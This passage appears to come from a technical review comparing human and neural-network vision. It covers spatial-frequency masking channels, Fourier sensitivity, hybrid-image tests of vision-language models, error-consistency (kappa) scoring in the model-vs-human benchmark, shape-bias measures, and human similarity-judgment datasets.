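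In all three encoders, the correlation averaged over the bands rose from 0.26–0.42 at the first stage, where the network cuts the image into patches, to 0.71–0.76 in the middle, then fell to 0.51–0.56 at the output. Frequency information is therefore easier to extract from a middle layer than from the output of the same network.

The low score at the first stage does not mean that the information was missing, since later layers can only use what earlier ones pass on. The first stage is a linear operation on pixels, and Kitessa and Zhao averaged its activity over all patches. A linear model cannot calculate the energy in a band from that average, because energy is a squared quantity. They state that their method measures linearly accessible information, not total information. They also left out color and the direction of stripes.

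CLIP ends by compressing its image vector into the space it shares with text. To see whether this step favored some frequencies, Kitessa and Zhao compared it with 20 random projections to the same size, and found hardly any difference in any band. DINOv2 has no such step, so they compared two summaries of its last layer, the average over all patches and the network's own summary vector. On ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.60 for the average and 0.51 for the summary vector. The loss affected every band and was largest at low to middle frequencies.

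These correlations come from ordinary photographs, in which most of the pattern is well above threshold, so we cannot use them to infer how faint a grating DINOv2 would detect. But they do show that a contrast test on DINOv2 can give different results for the patches and the summary vector, even within the same layer.

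## Measuring which frequencies recognition relies on

Contrast thresholds measure only detection. To find out which frequencies recognition relies on, experimenters disturb some frequencies and measure how much performance drops. The main method is critical-band masking, which adds noise to one frequency band at a time.

### Masking one band at a time

Harvey Fletcher used the method in 1940 to study hearing. Noise hides a tone mainly when its frequency is close to the tone's, so the width of the ear's filter can be estimated from the range of noise frequencies that hide the tone. In 1994, Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli applied the same logic to letters and found that people recognize them through a single narrow band of spatial frequencies, called the observer's recognition channel. In later measurements, the channel for letters was 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide.

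Letters are fairly uniform, whereas photographs contain objects and details of many sizes, so people might need a wider channel for them. Subramanian and colleagues, a group that includes Pelli, tested this with 14 people and 76 networks:

1. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and truck, cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels and turned them gray.
2. They reduced the contrast to 20% of the original, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.
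3. They added random noise in one of seven bands, each an octave wide, centered on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. Four strengths in seven bands, plus the noise-free pictures, make 29 conditions with a little over 30 pictures each.
4. People chose one of 16 category buttons and had as long as they liked. For the networks, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet labels that belong to each category and took the highest average as the answer.
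5. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. Guessing would give about 6%.

They then converted the thresholds to a scale of noise sensitivity. A band scores 4 if noise of 0.02 is enough to bring accuracy down to 50%, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08 and 1 for 0.16. It scores 0 if even the strongest noise is not enough. With the bands numbered from x = 0 (coarsest) to x = 6 (finest), they fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

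f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here A is the height of the peak, μ its position and σ the spread. The center of the channel is 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image. Its bandwidth is the distance between the two points where the curve has half its peak height. At those points (x − μ)² equals σ² × ln 4, and one step in x is one octave, so

bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.355σ

For the averaged human data, μ is 4.5 and σ is about 0.425, which gives a center of 39.6 cycles per image and a bandwidth of 1.00 octave. For ResNet-50, μ is 4.49 and σ is 1.69, which gives almost the same center, 39.3 cycles per image, but a bandwidth of 3.98 octaves.

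All 76 networks had wider channels than people, ranging from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. Subramanian and colleagues summarize this as two to four times the human width, although the widest is six times as wide. Coarse or fine noise that hardly affects a person can therefore make a network fail.

Networks with narrower channels also had a stronger shape bias, meaning they chose shape over texture more often. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and width, center frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explained 51%. With 76 networks, three unrelated measurements would explain about 4% by chance, so chance does not explain the relationship. But many of these networks are closely related, and differences between families in training data or size could affect both channel width and shape bias.

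### How precise the human octave is

The human bandwidth of 1.00 octave is less exact than it looks. The fitted human curve has a height of about 2 at the two tested bands on either side of its peak, 28 and 56 cycles per image, and is practically zero at the other five. So noise brought people down to 50% only in two neighboring bands, and the peak of 4 lies between them, where nothing was measured. A bell curve with a peak of 3 and a bandwidth of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and stay below 0.1 at the other five bands.

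The noise bands are an octave wide, so the method cannot distinguish a channel of one octave from a much narrower one. It may also underestimate the human bandwidth, because averaging people before fitting hides differences between them. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person separately, the mean bandwidth was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The narrowest channel among the 76 networks is 1.6 times as wide as that mean, so the human channel is still narrower than all of theirs, but the ratio is uncertain.

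It is also unclear how well the one-octave width generalizes. Subramanian and colleagues call the channel a canonical feature of human recognition because they found about the same width for objects as others had for letters and gratings. For faces, *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition* cites experiments that found a band about 2 octaves wide, centered on 10 to 15 cycles per face. Converting cycles per face to cycles per image depends on the size of the face. If a face fills half the width of a picture, 10 to 15 cycles per face equal 20 to 30 cycles per image. ImageNet objects vary in size, so a fixed number of cycles per image corresponds to different details in different pictures.

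The online test controlled neither viewing distance nor viewing time. People, unlike networks, could lean back or squint to blur fine noise, which would make the upper side of the human channel look narrower than it is. But blur would not remove coarse noise, and people also tolerated noise at 14 cycles per image and below. The difference between people and networks at low frequencies is therefore less likely to come from the viewing conditions.

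The figure of 39.6 is worth checking before reuse, because the paper describes the noise bands inconsistently. The main text gives 112 cycles per image as the center of the top band, while the supplement says that band runs from 112 to 224. If the labels mark the lower edges of the bands, the human channel lies half an octave higher, at 56. This would not affect the comparison with networks, which received the same noise.

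### What makes a network channel look wide

The upper half-height point of ResNet-50's curve lies at about 156 cycles per image. A row of 224 pixels can carry only 112 cycles, so that point is an extrapolation based on the symmetry of the bell curve. The problem is worse for wider channels. The centers of the lowest and highest noise bands are 6 octaves apart, and the widest network channel, at 5.98 octaves, nearly fills that range. A width this large means that noise hurt the network at almost every tested frequency, but it doesn't establish where the channel ends. A difference between 5 and 6 octaves, for example, therefore deserves little weight.

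The scores are coarse, too. Noise strength doubles at each step, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have the same fitted values to two decimals. With 34 pictures per condition, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

The fitted width also depends on how sensitive an observer is to noise overall. Suppose an observer's accuracy falls to 50% at a noise level of 0.08 in two middle bands, and would fall to 50% at 0.32 in the bands next to them. The experiment only tests noise up to 0.16, so the middle bands score 2 and their neighbors score 0. If the observer were four times as sensitive to noise in every band, the thresholds would drop to 0.02 and 0.08 and the scores would rise to 4 and 2. The fitted channel would then be much wider, even though the observer's relative sensitivity to different frequencies had not changed.

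Networks could be fragile in this way because they learned from color photographs with normal contrast. Subramanian and colleagues started with 88 networks and excluded 12 that scored below 50% on the gray, low-contrast pictures without noise. The other 76 lost very little accuracy from the change. For some of them, the researchers also tried a relative threshold, the noise at which a network loses half of its noise-free accuracy, and found very similar channels. Unfamiliar pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, a relative threshold does not correct for general fragility to noise, because the strongest noise is still 0.16.

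### Adversarial training and channel width

In adversarial training, a network learns to correctly label images with adversarial perturbations. Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of this training, from 0 to 5 on its developers' scale. Stronger training made the networks more robust to attack but also widened their channels, moving them further from the human channel. Within this group, wider channels were associated with greater robustness, and the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in robustness.

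That 66% is much weaker evidence than the 51% for shape bias. The group had at most ten networks, and with ten, three random numbers per network would explain a third of the variance on average. The supplement lists the three strongest versions among the 12 networks left out of the test, which would leave seven. With seven, random numbers would explain half the variance on average. The result also depends on the attack. The researchers let each pixel change by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about six times the common limit of 4/255. When they repeated the analysis with 4/255, the correlation with channel width was no longer significant. They suspect this attack was too weak to separate the networks, since even light adversarial training protected against it.

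The bandwidth widens less steadily than the main text suggests. The fitted values in the supplement give a bandwidth of 4.5 octaves without adversarial training, 3.9 at strengths 0.03 and 0.05, 4.9 at 0.1 and 6.4 at 0.25. The main text reports a lower maximum, 5.98 octaves, and attributes it to a network that the supplement lists as excluded. Because the main text and the supplement contradict each other, the direction of the effect at higher strengths is more reliable than any single width.

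Low contrast could account for part of the effect. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images, which puts them close to the 50% threshold before any noise is added. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) cite a case in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on small images with severely lowered contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. A little noise in any band would push a network that starts at 55% down to 50%, so its channel would look wide whatever frequencies it relied on.

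Subramanian and colleagues end by suggesting that narrowing a network's channel might make the network more robust. Their only evidence from changing a network's training is against this, because adversarial training made the channel wider and the network more robust. To test the suggestion, researchers have to change the frequency preference directly.

### Newer and larger models

*VFA* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) ran the same masking test on more than 1,200 models. Channels were narrower in larger models and in models trained on ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. The researchers extrapolated the trend with size and predicted that models would match the one-octave width of the human channel at about 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

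One of their own models, a large version of BEiT-V2, had already passed that mark at about a hundredth of the size, with a bandwidth of 0.83 octaves. BEiT-V2 is a vision transformer that learned partly from the outputs of CLIP. The same architecture trained without ImageNet-22K had a bandwidth of 2.11 octaves. CLIP had 2.76 and a larger OpenCLIP model had 2.89, so training with captions alone did not produce a narrow channel. Further training on the standard 1,000 ImageNet categories widened the OpenCLIP model's channel to 3.75 octaves.

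The 2023 finding that every network has a channel at least twice as wide as the human one therefore no longer holds. Channel width is also a poor measure of human-like recognition in general. The BEiT-V2 model with the 0.83-octave channel had a shape bias of only 0.56, against 0.96 for people. Its narrow channel may partly reflect a general tolerance of noise, because a model that withstands the strongest noise in most bands scores 0 in those bands and gets a narrow curve. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues report that several models did better than people on the noisy pictures, which fits this explanation.

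They also found that models with narrower channels were more accurate on 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes. They call the correlation of −0.4 strong, but it accounts for 16% of the variance and was computed across models that differ in architecture, size and training data. Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture fixed by comparing 48 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. They also improved the masking test by using all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 categories, and by setting thresholds relative to each network's noise-free accuracy. No bias they measured, including channel properties, predicted generalization across all their benchmarks.

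### Removing a band

An experimenter can also filter a band out, rather than add noise to it, and measure the remaining accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper did this alongside the masking test. They kept only the lowest or only the highest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of frequencies, divided each network's accuracy on the filtered pictures by its accuracy on the originals, and averaged the four ratios. Wolff and colleagues instead use filters to find the input that makes a model's errors most like human ones.

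Subramanian and colleagues note that removal and noise give different results in people. A likely reason is that photographs are redundant. If an object's outline is visible in two bands, an observer who loses one can use the other, so removal tests whether the observer can manage without a band. Noise adds false edges to the band instead, so it also tests whether the observer can ignore that band. A network can have a wide channel in the masking test simply because it never learned to ignore bands it doesn't need.

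The result of filtering also depends on whether the network trained on filtered pictures. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed most frequencies. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of color, yet accuracy was above 30% across 1,000 categories. With only the highest left, the pictures were nearly invisible to people, yet accuracy was about 50%. These results show how much information about the label is available in bands that people would find useless, but not how much a network uses those bands when it has the whole picture.

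### Adding a single wave

Yin and colleagues also developed a finer version of the noise test. They added a sine-wave pattern with one frequency and direction to every test picture and recorded the error rate. Repeating this for each frequency and direction gives a Fourier heat map, a square image with the lowest frequencies in the middle, where the color of each point shows the error rate. All the waves had the same total strength, which for ImageNet was a norm of 15.7 per color channel. Spread over 224 by 224 pixels, this is a standard deviation of 0.07, similar to the middle noise strengths in the masking test.

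Networks with ordinary training made many errors on images with added waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves pushed the error rate on ImageNet above 90%, although people could still easily see what the pictures showed. Networks trained with random noise made far fewer errors with high-frequency waves but more at the very lowest frequencies. On small images, the same was true of networks with adversarial training.

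This agrees with the masking results for ordinary networks, which are vulnerable over a wide range of frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, the heat map shows sensitivity moving toward low frequencies, while masking shows a wider channel. Both could be true if the channel expands mainly toward lower frequencies. But the masking experiment used low-contrast pictures and the heat map did not, so the networks' weakness at low contrast could also explain the difference. A heat map made with the gray, low-contrast pictures would help to decide between these explanations.

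Yin and colleagues also found that frequency content doesn't fully explain which disturbances a network can handle. Fog on a picture consists mostly of low frequencies, so they trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog, expecting this to make it cope better with fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on foggy pictures fell at every severity, from 74% to 46% at the highest. Two disturbances with the same frequency content can differ in how their waves line up, and a network may handle one much better than the other. A channel measured with random noise is therefore weak evidence about sensitivity to fog, shadows or other structured disturbances in the same band.

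Later methods measure frequency sensitivity without adding waves one by one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) calculates it from the network's gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. Both methods need access to the inside of the network, so they can't be used on people, whereas noise and filtering work on people and networks.

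### Two objects in one picture

A hybrid image combines the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, for example a blurry shark with the fine lines of a clock. The observer names what the image shows, and the answer indicates which frequency band the observer relied on. The test resembles the cat with elephant skin, but it pits low frequencies against high ones instead of shape against texture. The score is calculated like shape bias, with low-frequency choices in place of shape choices. Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva used such images with people in 1994.

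The first results for multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, were mixed. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the low-frequency object 34.5% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 7B chose it 52.4% of the time. From these figures, InternVL-Chat seems biased toward fine detail, while LLaVA-NeXT seems to have no bias either way.

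*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) shows why that conclusion would be premature. The researchers made 1,680 hybrids from pictures of 16 kinds of objects and asked models to pick the best description from a list. In the main experiment, the low-frequency picture supplied everything below 15% of the maximum frequency. They then retested four models at other cutoffs. The pictures are 448 pixels wide and can carry up to 224 cycles, so the cutoffs can also be stated in cycles per image.

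| Cutoff, share of maximum frequency | Cutoff, cycles per image | Low-frequency choices, four models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | at most 1.3% |
| 15% | 34 | 42.1–60.4% |
| 30% | 67 | 92.7–96.4% |
| 50% and above | 112 and above | at least 99.9% |

As the cutoff changed, all four models switched from almost always choosing the high-frequency object to almost always choosing the low-frequency one. They differed much from each other only at the 15% cutoff. So saying "this model prefers high frequencies" is meaningless without giving the cutoff.

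We would expect this switch from the masking results. At a cutoff of 11 cycles per image, the whole band from 28 to 56 cycles, where noise disrupts human recognition, comes from the high-frequency picture. At 34 the cutoff falls inside the band, and at 67 the whole band comes from the low-frequency picture. An observer who used only this band would therefore switch as the models did. An observer with a much wider channel and a similar center would too, so hybrids show roughly where the balance point lies but not how wide the channel is. To compare observers, an experimenter should test several cutoffs and report the one at which each observer chooses the two objects equally often.

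At the 15% cutoff, people chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, more than any model in the study. The participants saw the pictures on their own phones at unknown distances. From far away or on a small screen, the fine lines of a hybrid fade and the blurry object becomes easier to see than the lines. Gavrikov and colleagues say that this probably contributed to the human score. They did not report human results for the other cutoffs, so we do not know how far the human balance point is from that of the models.

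Changing a model's effective resolution produced a similar shift. Gemma-4-E4B divides a picture into visual tokens, each summarizing one region, and users can limit the number of tokens. The model chose the low-frequency object 42.1% of the time with the default limit of 1,120 tokens, 60.5% with 280, and 80.5% with 70, which is about the same as people on their phones. The model's weights were identical throughout. An apparent difference in frequency preference between two models, or between a model and people, may therefore be partly a difference in how finely they sample the picture.

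A model's choice also doesn't show whether it could have named the other object. Optimized instructions to attend to one band had a limited effect on InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, raising low-frequency choices to at most 67.5% and high-frequency choices to at most 58.2%. Gavrikov and colleagues then froze both models and trained a small set of extra vectors, which they fed into the image encoder along with the picture. With vectors trained for low frequencies, both models named the low-frequency object at least 98.8% of the time. With vectors trained for high frequencies, one model named the high-frequency object 98.7% of the time and the other 87.4%. The training and test pictures showed different kinds of objects, so memorized answers don't explain these results. The models had enough information about both objects, even when they named only one.

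## Scoring agreement between human and model judgments

Noise, filters and hybrid images show which frequencies an observer relies on. But two observers could rely on the same frequencies and still give different answers, so researchers also compare the answers. They show people and models the same images and measure whether both label the same images correctly, or whether both judge the same images to be similar. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

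### The model-vs-human benchmark

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark with 17 datasets. Five datasets each contain one kind of picture: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs in the style of a painting, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The other 12 contain photographs with distortions such as noise, low contrast or missing frequencies, mostly at several strengths.

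The 90 participants sat in a darkened room, 107 centimeters from a monitor. Each picture spanned 3 degrees of visual angle and stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern then replaced it, to limit further processing in the brain, and the participant chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The researchers collected 85,120 trials and ran 52 networks on the same pictures. The short exposure makes people more comparable to a network that processes a picture in a single pass, but the benchmark therefore measures agreement with people who saw each picture only briefly and might do better with more time.

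The benchmark has three scores:

- **Accuracy difference** is the squared gap between the model's accuracy and a person's, averaged over people, conditions and datasets. Accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80 contribute 0.0025. The score can be zero even if the two fail on completely different pictures.
- **Observed consistency** is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if they share no errors.
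- **Error consistency** corrects observed consistency for the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance.

Later papers don't always use the same three measures. Wolff and colleagues list error consistency, shape bias and accuracy on the altered pictures. The change matters for models that are more accurate than people, because the original accuracy score penalizes them for exceeding human accuracy, while the later one rewards them for it.

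### Working out error consistency

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Despite its name, it also counts shared successes. They kept the name because people and networks are usually right on most pictures, so their few errors say the most about how they differ. The score is Cohen's kappa, calculated on whether each answer was right or wrong:

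κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement and p_exp is the agreement expected by chance. For two observers with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 75 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, then

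κ = (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.29

In this case both are right on 65 pictures and both are wrong on 10, each five more than chance predicts.

The model makes five more errors than the person, so they must disagree on at least five pictures. Agreement can be at most 95%, so the highest possible kappa at these accuracies is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, rather than 1. The observed 0.29 is about a third of that maximum.

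Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. In their interpretation, the model copies the person's result on some pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results copied. If their accuracies differ, the share depends on who copies from whom. In the example, the model would have copied 31% of the person's results, or the person would have copied 27% of the model's.

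If people are right on exactly half of the pictures, kappa equals the share of human results that the model copied, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend such pictures for comparing models with different accuracies. Accuracy still limits kappa, however. A model that gets 90% of these pictures right cannot have a kappa above 0.2, because half of the human results are errors, and copying more than 20% of them would put the model's error rate above 10%.

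Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it a truck, that counts as agreement. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, add a second score, misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same label when both are wrong.

### Why accuracy and consistency trade off

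A model that makes no errors has a kappa of 0 with any person who makes some. If the person is right on 80% of the pictures, the two agree on 80%, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Beyond a certain point, greater accuracy must therefore reduce consistency.

Wolff and colleagues calculated this limit for model-vs-human. They started from the record of which pictures each person got right, and searched for the set of right and wrong answers that would have the highest average kappa with all of these people. Kappa can be rewritten as

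κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

where p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's and r is the share of pictures that both get right. Once p is fixed, only r depends on which pictures the model gets right. If the model is to get k pictures right, its best choice is roughly the k pictures that most people got right. (The exact calculation gives people slightly different weights.) The researchers did this for every k in every condition and combined the results into a frontier, which shows the highest possible consistency at each accuracy. The peak is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. As accuracy approaches 1, the highest possible consistency approaches 0.

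This peak is well above the average consistency between people, 0.43. That is possible because a model can agree with the majority, while each person also makes errors that the others don't share. Suppose three people each get half of the pictures right and their errors are unrelated, so their kappa with each other is 0. A model that is right exactly when at least two of them are right agrees with each person on 75% of the pictures, which gives a kappa of 0.5.

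The peak of 0.674 is not a realistic target, because the calculation uses people's recorded answers, including random slips that no model could predict. Human consistency of 0.43 is a more useful reference, although a good model could exceed it. Wolff and colleagues report these scores for people and three models:

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
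| People (average) | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

Of the three models, the most accurate is the least consistent with people, and the one closest to human accuracy is the most consistent. Three models are too few to show a trend, but OpenCLIP models also tended to be most consistent with people when their accuracy was close to human. Blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP ViT-H-14's consistency to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy to 0.72, so some of the gain in consistency may come from its accuracy being closer to that of people.

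The trade-off may also help explain the main result from 2021. On five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflicts and low-pass filtering), people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate a network was, the more human-like its errors were. On the other 12, networks had overtaken people in accuracy, and the more accurate networks were no more consistent with people in their errors. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them.

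On sketches, most networks made errors on the same pictures, regardless of architecture or training objective. The trade-off does not explain this similarity. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks with similar training data learn the same shortcuts. In support, they found that two different architectures trained on the same dataset agreed more than two copies of one architecture trained on very different datasets.

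### How certain the scores are

Because kappa depends on a limited number of errors, a few pictures can change it noticeably. Klein and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a random set of the same size from the original pictures, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa each time. The middle 95% of these values form a confidence interval. In their simulations, this interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the model-vs-human benchmark. Most conditions in that benchmark have between 160 and 640 pictures, though averaging over conditions makes the final score more precise than the score for any single condition.

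The gap between people and models held up in this analysis, but many differences between models did not. Each of the 52 models had an interval that overlapped those of its neighbors in the ranking. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. A tau of 0.88 means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order (the paper says 88%). The broad ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the order of neighboring models is uncertain. On Brain-Score, a platform that ranks networks by their similarity to brain recordings and human behavior, any of the top ten models on this measure could have ranked second.

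These intervals may still be too narrow, because the method as described resamples pictures but not people, and each dataset typically had only four to six observers. The estimate of kappa is also biased downward when there are few trials and accuracies are near 0% or 100%. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. The 75% target conflicts somewhat with their advice to use pictures that people get right half the time. Kappa is easier to interpret at 50%, but easier pictures keep participants motivated.

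### What shape bias leaves out

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so even an untrained network can score fairly high. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports a shape bias of 0.466 for an untrained AlexNet with random connection strengths. The network named the shape on only 5.75% of the pictures, about what guessing among 16 categories would give. A guesser hits shape and texture equally often, so its expected shape bias is 0.5, more than twice the 0.22 of the trained ResNet-50 in the original experiment.

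They propose a corrected score:

corrected score = √(shape bias × share of all pictures on which the observer names the shape)

For the untrained AlexNet, this is √(0.466 × 0.0575), or 0.16. None of the more than 100 trained networks classified more than 52.5% of the pictures by shape. Higher shape bias came at least as much from fewer texture choices as from more shape choices.

Burgert and colleagues, who dispute that ImageNet networks are biased toward texture, also criticize the original experiment. Style transfer carries over colors and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a choice that seems based on texture may be based on a fragment of shape. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons of the categories, which may have nudged them toward shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues ran their own experiment, which removed one cue at a time and had 20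 people choose from written category names instead.

That experiment also showed how much training matters. On pictures cut into small, shuffled pieces, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy with a modern training recipe, up from 28% with the conventional one. CLIP kept 76%, the same as people, and stayed within about 3 percentage points of them for every cue. Some of these gains may come from distortions in modern training that resemble the test, since it often includes changes such as cutting out patches. Also, a ResNet-50 had classified most of the test pictures with high confidence. Losing as much accuracy as people do doesn't mean a model makes the same errors, and OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a related model, is far from human error consistency.

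Neither test isolates the overall arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures sensitivity to this arrangement with pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square patches. The patches might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it labels both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a network cannot succeed by recognizing textures alone.

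The study tested 86 networks. Training on stylized pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. Across all the networks, shape bias explained only 41% of the variance in anagram scores. An increase in shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use overall shape. ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably predict the anagram score either. A ViT-B/16 network trained on category labels had 76% accuracy and solved 24% of the anagrams, while one trained on images with text had 75% accuracy and solved 78%.

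### Asking people which images are alike

Two observers can agree on the label for every picture and still disagree about whether a dog looks more like a wolf or a cat. In similarity experiments, people compare images instead of labeling them, and researchers check whether distances between a model's representations of the images predict people's answers. The five datasets below differ in what people compare.

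| Dataset | What people see | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| TID2013 | A photograph and a distorted copy | How large the visible difference is |
| BAPPS | A small image patch and two distorted copies | Which copy is closer to the original |
| NIGHTS | An image and two close variations from an image generator | Which variation is more similar |
| THINGS | Photographs of three objects | Which is the odd one out |
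| Levels | Three images, from distant or closely related categories | Which is the odd one out |

TID2013 contains 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, for a total of 3,000 distorted copies. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues fed each photograph and its distorted copies into a network, measured the distance between the outputs for the original and each copy, and correlated these distances with the human ratings. BAPPS, from Richard Zhang and colleagues, also uses distorted images but records people's choices instead of ratings. Both datasets therefore test sensitivity to changes that usually leave the image's content intact.

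The images in NIGHTS, from Stephanie Fu and colleagues, show nearly the same thing and differ in properties such as pose, layout or color. THINGS, from Martin Hebart and colleagues, covers 1,854 kinds of objects, so the answers depend much more on meaning. Levels, from Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, varies how closely the three images in a triplet are related. Some triplets combine very different categories, some contain only related ones, such as several kinds of animals, and others contain two images from one class and one from another. A model may separate animals from vehicles as people do but group dog breeds differently. Levels can reveal this, whereas an average over random triplets would mostly reflect the broad distinctions.

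A single correlation can hide agreement as well as disagreement. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, of how similar rocks look. Most of the 64,620 possible pairs of the 360 rocks had only one or two human ratings. Correlations were modest for single pairs but strong for averages over 30 types of rock, probably because averaging reduces the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. GPT-4o's positions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red-green hue. With two more dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings had contained human-like information about hue that eight dimensions were too few to show clearly.

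Averages over people can also hide real differences between individuals. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 images inside a circle, placing similar images close together. They adjusted models of each person's brain activity to fit similarity judgments. Fitting the models to judgments typical of people in general improved their match with individuals, but only fitting them to personalized judgments also captured which people judged alike. A model that agrees poorly with one person may therefore resemble other people more.

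### How context changes the answer

People's similarity judgments depend on what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The odd one out is the dog if the images are grouped by vehicles, or the canoe if they are grouped by animals. With a picture of a deer as context, people's answers made the canoe the odd one out, while a model with fixed representations chose the dog.

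Born and colleagues therefore let the context image change how much each direction in the model's representation counts toward similarity. This improved predictions of human choices by up to 15% over a model that ignored context. The gain appeared in all three types of network they tested, including versions already fine-tuned on human similarity judgments.

This result is less surprising given how the researchers collected the human answers. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the center, rather than choosing an odd one out. The researchers then combined those two with one of the other six and treated that one as odd. The canoe was therefore odd because people had found it less similar to the deer than the other two images were, and a model that wasn't shown the deer lacked part of the question people had answered. This is good evidence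 that a fair comparison must give people and models the same context, but weaker evidence about how context affects ordinary odd-one-out judgments, where the third image already serves as context for the other two.

### Why rankings differ between benchmarks

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compares 80 models on 69 measures of similarity to human behavior or to brain recordings. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, and some correlations between behavioral and brain scores were negative. Noise must account for part of the low agreement. If half of the variance in each of two scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. But noise alone would not produce the consistent reversals that several studies have found.

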